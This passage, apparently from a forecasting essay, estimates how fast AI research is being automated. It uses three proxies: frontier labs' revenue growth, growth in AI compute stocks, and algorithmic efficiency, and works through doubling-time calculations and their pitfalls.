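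A forecaster interested in the Automated Coder would follow the leading company. Reuters reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. The leading company's run rate therefore went from OpenAI's $20 billion at the start of the year to Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October, doubling every 5.0 months. This is close to the result for the companies' combined revenue, and much slower than Anthropic's own growth.

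### Why short windows mislead

In August 2026, reports put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the run rate was nearing $70 billion. If the two figures were six weeks apart, revenue was doubling every 1.9 months, a rate that would multiply it almost ninetyfold in a year.

Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The earlier figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI uses net accounting and records only its own share. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate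 gap* (2026), investors had taken $40 billion as the August figure and added the 70% growth OpenAI later reported to them.

With $50 billion as the September figure, the doubling time over the same six weeks is 4.7 months. Revenue did not grow from the end of September to the end of November, so it has no doubling time for that period. Within four months, one company's run rate thus seemed to be doubling every two months, then every five months, and then not growing.

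The August figure is disputed. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, says the $40 billion also comes from adjusting OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method. If the adjustment was as large as in September, the August run rate on OpenAI's own accounting was only about $29 billion. Third-quarter revenue could then hardly have exceeded $8.9 billion, even if July was as good as August. But OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is an annual rate of $40 billion, so the August figure was probably about right without adjustment.

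A small error in a revenue figure distorts the estimated doubling time more over a short period than over a long one. Suppose revenue doubles every five months, but the final figure is 10% too high. The forecaster would calculate a doubling time of 3.4 months from six weeks of data and 4.7 months from a year of data. If the final figure is 10% too low, she would get 10.1 months from six weeks and 5.3 months from a year.

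Anthropic's run rate is also volatile from month to month. Ehsan explains that the company adds 13 times its usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can inflate the total. The run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion over August and September, a doubling time of 16 months, and then to $81 billion in October, a doubling time of 5.3 months.

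The revenue that companies record in their accounts for completed quarters is a safer source. Anthropic published these figures in its October 2026 application to list its shares, and added the third quarter in an amended version a week later. The table's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's $4.6 billion minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Doubling time since the previous quarter (calculated) |
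|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.1 billion (calculated) | 5.2 months |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.5 months |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.3 months |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 5.4 months |

Anthropic's revenue doubled every 3.3 months over the year, but the rate in individual quarters varied by more than a factor of two. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter and nearly tripled from a year earlier. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue was doubling every 5.3 months between the second and third quarters, and about every 4.8 months over the year. The 4.8-month figure is the best single estimate from revenue because it includes both companies, uses completed quarters and compares the same season in both years.

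### Linking revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project takes a less direct approach. Instead of extending revenue along the calendar, it fits the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Chip makers such as Nvidia do not count as developers.) In the past, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15)

where *R*₀ and *E*₀ are today's revenue and index score, and *R* and *E* are their future values. A rise of 4.5 points doubles revenue. At 15 points a year, the rate the Project assumes, revenue grows 10x a year and doubles every 3.6 months.

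Unlike an exponential in time, this method's revenue forecast can respond to changes in the pace of AI progress. If companies build data centres more slowly and the index rises by only 10 points a year, revenue grows 4.6x a year and doubles every 5.4 months. If automated research speeds up progress, the formula gives faster revenue growth.

But the fit attributes all past revenue growth to capability. The Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of compute that companies use to serve customers, and that the relation between capability and revenue may not be exponential even with these held constant. It therefore expected growth to slow and chose a current rate of 5x to 7x a year instead of Anthropic's 10x. At that rate, revenue doubles every 4.3 to 5.2 months. If the index still rises by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue now corresponds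 to a rise of 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

The later figures support the lower rate. The combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 5x to 6x in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter growth was equivalent to 4.6x a year, slightly below the Project's range.

To forecast the Automated Coder, the Project must also guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches that milestone. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October 2026. If it grew 5x a year, it would reach $300 billion in 10 months and $3 trillion in 27 months. At 7x a year, it would reach them in 8 and 22 months. Choosing between these two revenue levels moves the date by more than a year, while choosing between the two growth rates moves it by five months at most. This is one reason the Project gives more weight to coding uplift. The revenue level affects only the date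 of the milestone, so a forecaster who just wants a doubling time doesn't need to guess it.

### Adoption

Revenue can grow because AI improves or because more people start using it. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while. Growth in users could make the doubling time of revenue much shorter than that of spending per user. Suppose revenue grows sixfold in a year while the number of users triples. Spending per user then doubles in 12 months, while total revenue doubles every 4.6 months.

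New customers explain only part of Anthropic's growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose by about 1,200%, or 13-fold, over twelve months, and that its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before, was about 900%. If both figures cover the same period, customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much, which accounts for about 70% of the later revenue. But net revenue retention does not separate the effect of better capability from that of wider adoption. If a bank that is already a customer expands Claude Code from 100 engineers to 900, it spends nine times as much even if the tool has not improved.

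Capability and adoption are also hard to separate because better AI attracts users. You and Bye suggest that growth surged in 2026 because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's quarterly figures fit this explanation. Its revenue doubled about every five months before the surge, about twice as fast during it, and every five months again afterwards. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release, rising from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023 before growth slowed to 3x in 2024.

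Revenue growth over several waves of adoption is a reasonable guide to progress if each improvement in AI starts a new wave. But if coding agents were the last big wave for some time, even a full year's growth is too fast to extrapolate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) leaves open whether demand for Claude Code and similar products is nearing saturation. Big Technology's *Eight Thoughts On Anthropic's IPO (And What Comes Next)* (2026) describes runaway spending in the first half of the year, followed by tighter budgets. Some of the surge therefore probably came from customers buying more AI than they needed, so third-quarter growth is a better guide than growth in the first two quarters.

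A constant delay in adoption distorts the estimate less. If customers always take six months to make use of a better model, revenue follows capability six months late but grows at the same rate. The delay matters when the rate changes, because an acceleration in research would not appear in revenue until six months later.

### Market share

Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together cancels out the effect of customers moving between them. This mattered in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI recovered and Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth to the quality of its models relative to its rivals' and to restrictions on how customers' data is handled in one of its models. If he is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's progress, because a company can lose customers even as its models improve if its rivals'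 models improve faster.

The sum does not capture customers who leave both companies. Big Technology mentions freely downloadable models, cheap models from companies such as Meta, and software that sends easy tasks to cheaper models. When a business moves its work to a model on its own servers, the AI may do as much as before, but the revenue disappears from the sum, so the sum's growth could understate the growth of AI's usefulness. Other companies devoted to developing models each had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye, so this problem has probably been small so far.

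A few large customers can also affect total revenue. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If revenue doubles every five months and a customer providing 5% of it leaves, the estimated doubling time is 5.7 months when measured over a single quarter but 5.2 months when measured over a year.

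### Gross and net accounting

The sum combines Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's partly net revenue. This affects the level much more than the growth rate, because adding the same percentage to every reading leaves the growth rate unchanged. But the difference between gross and net revenue grows if companies sell more through cloud providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, and that the fees it paid to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year.

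Even so, the correction is small. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, doubling every 3.1 months. Subtracting the partners' fees lengthens the doubling time to between 3.2 and 3.4 months, depending on how much of the $120 million Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in early 2025 went to those fees.

Switching methods partway through a series distorts the estimate more. Starting from the combined $30 billion at the beginning of 2026, revenue appears to double every 4.0 months if we use the inflated $70 billion for OpenAI in September, and every 4.5 months if we use the corrected $50 billion. The error is smaller than it is over six weeks, but still large enough to matter.

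### Prices and margins

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so when prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than the amount of work AI does. If a company halves its price and customers buy twice as much, AI does twice the work but revenue stays the same. AI companies often change their prices. Bloomberg credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

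The opposite happened for a time at Anthropic, which earned much more from each dollar it spent on compute. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was only 4 times as high, so revenue per dollar of that spending rose 3.7-fold. Without that rise, revenue would have doubled every 6 months instead of every 3.1.

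The company could have achieved this by running its models more efficiently, shifting compute from training to customers, raising its margins, or selling more valuable work. Only the last indicates greater capability, and the others can't continue at that pace for long. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026) cites a brokerage's calculation that revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. This drop supports the AI Futures Project's decision not to extrapolate Anthropic's growth of 10x a year.

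### Limited capacity

When demand exceeds an AI company's computing capacity, its revenue grows only as fast as it can add compute, however quickly its models improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic probably paid the higher price because it was short of compute, so its revenue growth in that quarter may understate the growth in demand.

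If capacity was the main limit on revenue, revenue should grow faster when more capacity becomes available. The brokerage cited by Business Today expects new data centres to outpace Anthropic's demand in early 2027. Continued slow growth then would suggest that weak demand rather than a shortage of chips was limiting revenue. A sudden jump would be ambiguous, because it could come from customers who had been waiting for capacity rather than from a recent improvement in AI. Revenue also helps pay for compute, so the two proxies are not independent.

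### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could improve at research without improving at the tasks customers pay for, or vice versa. Research needs fairly narrow capabilities, such as writing training code, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Revenue depends on a broad range of capabilities, from drafting contracts to processing invoices, and on factors unrelated to capability. For example, OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026, which could double its revenue without making its models any better at research.

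Even sales of coding tools can be a misleading measure of automation. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers that use Claude's answers to train their own models. Those developers are paying for training data, and the amount they buy depends more on their training plans than on how much work Claude can take over.

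Research ability could also grow faster than revenue. An AI company can train a model on its own code and research problems, which few customers share, and can use a model internally before selling it, or never sell it. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The more a company focuses on that goal, the less its sales indicate how much of its research it has automated.

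The third quarter of 2026 may be an early example. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, yet Mint reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure for the second quarter was eight times, but that compared all contributors with the average for 2021–2024. The different definitions could explain part of the jump, and more code does not necessarily mean more research, so the two figures are not enough to calculate a growth rate. They do suggest that automation inside the company may not have slowed when revenue growth did.

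For now, coding links the AI capabilities that earn revenue to those that automate AI research, because it is both a major source of AI revenue and a large part of research. A forecaster could get a closer estimate by tracking only revenue from coding tools, where companies publish it. The link will probably weaken as AI takes over more of the coding. The remaining research work will include choosing which experiments to run and judging whether surprising results are real, and few customers pay for AI to do either.

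## Estimating from the stock of compute

AI researchers run on chips, so a company's stock of chips limits how many it can run. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents on a tenth of its chips. If it doubles its stock and still uses a tenth for the agents, it can run 20,000. Research also needs chips for experiments, because testing a new idea usually means training or running a model. A forecaster can therefore use growth in compute as a proxy for growth in both AI labour and experiments.

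Cunningham and colleagues treat three kinds of compute as separate inputs. Inference compute runs finished models, including those that do research. Experimental compute tests ideas, and training compute turns the good ones into a better model. A shortage of any of them could hold up progress. If a company's AI researchers become far more capable but get no more chips for experiments, they may mostly produce more untested ideas.

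A forecaster has to decide whose compute to count and for what use. Published growth rates refer to the world's stock of AI chips, the stock available to one company, the compute used in a single training run, or the compute a company uses for research. These quantities are easy to confuse, and their doubling times range from about five to fourteen months.

### The world's chips

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity from chip sales. Its database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, so a chip with three times the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as three. It then fits an exponential trend to the total sold in each quarter. Emberson reports in *Global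 AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that this gives growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, a doubling time of seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives 90% confidence intervals of 2.7x to 4.1x for the growth rate and six to eight months for the doubling time.

The 3.3x trend includes the surge in chip sales that followed the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions to capacity grew roughly 6x a year in 2023 but only about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. New generations make the series uneven. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled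 in a single quarter of 2026, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5x is a better guide than 3.3x because it leaves out the surge.

Both rates describe sales, and the stock can grow at a different rate for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 20 million H100-equivalents had been on the market by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13.3 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, the stock will grow 2.7x to 53 million, a doubling time of 8.5 months. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth rate will fall towards 2.5x.

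Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. This delay affects the growth rate only if it changes. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said installation took about three months in May 2025 and a few weeks by the end of the year. If the whole industry had gone from three months to almost nothing within a year while the stock of chips sold tripled, the stock of running chips would have grown 3.9x, doubling every 6.1 months instead of every 7.6.

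A count in H100-equivalents measures arithmetic speed, but running AI agents also requires fast memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI took these into account and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, a doubling time of 5.5 months (calculated), while computing capacity grew 2.6x, a doubling time of 8.7 months (calculated). The shorter doubling time is better for forecasting how many AI workers the world's chips could run, and the longer one is better for forecasting how many training experiments they could run.

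### One company's chips

OpenAI is the easiest company to follow because it disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to computing power based on the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI was using. The result is about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by plausible rental prices gives a similar total.

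Over those two years, OpenAI's power capacity doubled every 7.4 months and its computing power every 5.9 months (both calculated). Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. The figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the doubling time of power capacity could be between 6.6 and 8.2 months.

For Anthropic, the best series is compute spending. Its spending has grown 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At 4x a year, spending doubles every 6.0 months, but the amount of compute a dollar buys changes. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would turn 4x growth in spending into 5.2x growth in compute, a doubling time of 5.0 months.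 In the first months of 2026, however, the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30%. If prices were 30% higher over a full year, 4x the spending would buy only 3.1x the compute, a doubling time of 7.4 months.

Google and Meta are harder to track because they divide their chips between AI development, cloud customers and services such as advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the compute of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That range is too wide for a forecaster to detect a doubling.

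### A single training run

Epoch AI estimates that the compute developers use to train their largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0 months across the interval). For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved.

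Training compute helps to explain how capable a model is, but it is a poor measure of the resources that go into research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* discusses a flagship model whose final training run was smaller than its predecessor's. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

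### The compute spent on research

Final training runs use a small part of a company's research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The other 90% or so went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. The share spent on final training runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

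The OpenAI estimate starts from press reports of documents the company showed to investors. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to $2 billion for research. The reports gave the research figure as $1 billion a year, with the cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two. If the cost was spread over three, R&D spending was $6 billion and final runs took 8% of it.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the end of the first quarter of 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher cost is less than a quarter of the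 $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere does not depend on the exact details of the run.

These are shares of spending rather than of calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs get twice as much work out of each chip-hour as experiments do, their 9.6% share of OpenAI's spending corresponds to 17.5% of its calculations.

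Research compute would be the most relevant quantity to track, but little is known about its growth. OpenAI's spending on it rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 14.2 months. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power, the doubling time was 9.8 months. Total compute spending rose faster, from $6.8 billion to about $16 billion, so the share going to R&D fell from 74% to 56% (calculated). The 2025 figures come from a projection and a press report, but they suggest that serving customers used a growing share of OpenAI's compute.

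| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| World chip sales, trend since 2022 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| World chip sales, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9.1 months |
| World chip stock, 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's chip stock, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 | 4x | 6.0 months |
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
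| OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8x | 14.2 months |

For a milestone at the leading company, such as the Automated Coder, a doubling time of about six months is a reasonable reading of this table, since both companies that might be in the lead have expanded at about that pace. This figure is an estimate of how fast the company could add AI workers if their ability stayed fixed and they always got the same share of its chips. In practice, models improve, which is why forecasters combine compute with algorithmic efficiency, and the share can change very quickly.

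### A hundredfold rise in six months

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new model, gives a rare figure for that share. It reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models that write code for the company's own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling time of 0.9 months, far shorter than any in the table.

Growth at this rate could not last. Coding inference's share of research compute cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of the period. OpenAI published neither the starting share nor the final one. If the share had reached 10% by July, it would reach 100% three months later at the same rate, leaving nothing for experiments or training. The practical ceiling is much lower. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will spend 5% to 10% of its total compute on running AI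 researchers and 35% on their experiments.

OpenAI also reported that its internal agents' use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rose about 22-fold in the same six months, doubling every 1.3 months. The gap between 22-fold and 100-fold could be because newer models needed more compute per token, or because the token count includes staff outside research who already used agents heavily at the start. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress by itself.

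Later figures show a similar pattern. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Willison (2026) describes the company's chart as rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June, staying roughly level into July and then climbing steeply. He guesses that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more per token, part of the rise came from higher prices rather than more work.

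Epoch AI estimates that this spending has recently been doubling about every month. After another year at that rate, the median researcher would use about $2.5 million of inference a day. Fewer than sixty such researchers would use up the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Use also grows faster than the work it replaces. OpenAI reports that until June 2026 its agents ran for less time than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. If agent time and human time were equal at the start of June, their ratio doubled every 1.5 months. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People probably hand over the most suitable tasks first, so each further doubling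 of use should add less. So the doubling time of AI use is better treated as a lower limit on the doubling time of automation than as an estimate of it.

### What the total hides

OpenAI's figures also show how little we can infer about research from the stock of chips. Suppose a company adds no chips for six months but raises the share running AI coders from 0.1% to 10%. Its compute for AI labour grows 100-fold, while its stock of chips doesn't grow and so has no doubling time. The company's other work loses only about a tenth of the chips it had been using.

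Companies can move compute between models within a week. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in certain training workloads fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the chips in those workloads and that the total fell by only about 2%, so an outsider who could see only the total would have missed the change.

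Within a single kind of work, chips with the same capacity can also do different amounts of arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training gets 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, gets less because it involves a lot of inference. If a company moved some of its chips from training at 25% of theoretical speed to reinforcement learning at 10%, those chips would do 60% less arithmetic, though the company would not necessarily make less progress.

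Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even with record investment, the industry is not buying enough compute to meet full demand. A company with too few chips must choose between serving paying customers now and running experiments that might improve next year's model. If customer demand surges, revenue and the compute stock can both grow quickly while research's share of compute shrinks, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025.

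A company can also increase its stock of compute by renting chips from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025, so the deal alone could have raised its stock by more than a quarter without adding any chips to the world's total. As with revenue, such a gain is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

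### If compute growth slows

The leading companies' compute cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80% in about three years (calculated). After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's, and its doubling time would lengthen from six months to about nine.

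To keep compute growing 4x a year beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

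Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower compute growth would mean for capability, which they measure by METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

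growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Here growth means the rate of exponential growth, so halving it turns 4x a year into 2x a year. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which need experimental compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If *A* improves too fast, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows. If *A* improves too slowly, growth picks up. It settles where *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

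growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. With γ = 0.5 and λ/β = 1, for example, the time horizon grows at the same rate as compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon and compute grew at almost the same rate in OpenAI's data for 2018–2025. Whatever the parameters, if a company's compute growth fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, its models' time horizon would take about 1.5 times as long to double.

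The result depends on γ staying constant, which Whitfill and colleagues tested with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines with a common slope. This fit explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and training data. But the trend flattened somewhat at the top, and Qwen's time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, not measured. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. If γ does fall as models grow, progress will slow even if compute grows at a steady rate.

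Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

The most important assumption for forecasting automated research is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. The main equations include neither human nor AI labour, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress, however good they become. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a feedback loop driven by software alone, and that the model would stop applying if such a loop began. An appendix adds human researchers to the model. In that version, if the research workforce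 keeps growing when compute growth slows, capability growth falls by less than the main model predicts.

Adding AI researchers would not remove the effect of a chip shortage either, because they need chips to run. A company whose compute growth slowed could still expand its AI workforce quickly by giving it a larger share of the chips, as OpenAI did in 2026, or by running more workers on each chip. The share can only rise so far, so over several years the number of AI workers could grow faster than the stock of chips only if hardware and software became more efficient.

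## Estimating from algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a third proxy for the automation of AI research. Better algorithms let a company get more out of the chips it already has, and finding them is a large part of an AI researcher's job. If AI systems are taking over that job, better algorithms should arrive faster. Unlike revenue and chip sales, algorithmic efficiency doesn't appear in company accounts, so forecasters have to estimate it from how capable AI models are and how much compute went into training them.

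### The same capability for less compute

The more direct method is to pick a level of capability, such as a test score, and find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. If one model needed 8 units of compute in January 2024 and another needed 2 in January 2025, the requirement fell fourfold in a year, so efficiency doubled every 6 months.

In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.5x a year, a doubling time of 8.9 months (calculated).

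Few models are equally capable, so a trend often depends on a handful of data points. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold over a year, with efficiency doubling every 13 days. The difference in compute probably reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of research progress.

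Comparing models that one company trained years apart is safer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to estimate that efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year, or doubled every 5 to 12 months.

### The growth that compute does not explain

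The other method starts with the total growth in capability, subtracts the part that extra compute explains, and attributes the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, which they call the Solow residual.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to the capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The paper assumes that

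*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is the capability score, *F* the training compute, *k* the effect of compute on capability and *b* the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same score with ln *F* lower by Δ*b*/*k*. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*), and algorithmic efficiency grows by that factor.

To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The average *k* was 0.168.

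Suppose the best model's score rises by 0.55 in a year, the average pace Ho and colleagues found at the frontier, and training compute grows fivefold. The extra compute explains 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, of the rise. The remaining 0.28 is Δ*b*. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of exp(0.28/0.168), or 5.3, and doubles every 5.0 months. In Ho and colleagues' data, Δ*b* was 0.297 a year, which gives annual growth of about 6x.

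The result is very sensitive to *k*, as the estimates from the three generations show:

| Models used to find *k* | *k* | Efficiency growth per year (95% interval) | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 5.2 months |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 6.0 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 2.8 months |

A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the growth in capability is attributed to compute and more to algorithms, and each point attributed to algorithms would take more compute to produce. Each value of *k* comes from only four models. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the average *k* would be 0.19, and efficiency in the worked example would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5.3x.

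### The estimates

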